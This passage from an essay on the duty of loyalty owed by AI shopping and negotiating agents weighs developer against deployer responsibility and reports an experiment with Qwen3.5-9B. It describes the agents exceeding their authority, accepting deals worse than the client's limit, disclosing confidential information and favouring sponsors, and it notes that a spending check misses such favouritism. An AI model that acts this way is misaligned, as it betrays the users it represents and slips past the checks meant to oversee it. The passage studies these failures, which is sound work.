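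It is less clear who would owe the duty. A human agent agrees to act for her client and can be sued if she betrays him, neither of which is true of a program. *AI Agents and the Law* traces the loyalty problem to the company that deploys the delegate, because that company can influence the delegate for its own benefit. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* argues that both developers and deployers of consumer AI agents should owe users a duty of loyalty, particularly in fields such as finance and health care. An audit could help divide responsibility between them. If a model favours sponsors only when the deployer's prompt pushes it to, the problem lies in the prompt. The developer is more likely to be responsible if the model favours certain shops whichever company deploys it.

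Desai (2026) argues that good software design can address several of these concerns better than rules made for people. Liu's results support this for some duties. When he added a program that checked binding steps before Qwen3.5-9B could take them, agreements worse than the client's limit fell from 4 percent of negotiations to zero, and breaches of authority fell from 12 to 2 percent. But the program did not read the delegate's messages, and the model revealed confidential information about as often as before. A spending check would likewise miss a delegate that favors a sponsor, because a $72 kettle passes an $80 limit.
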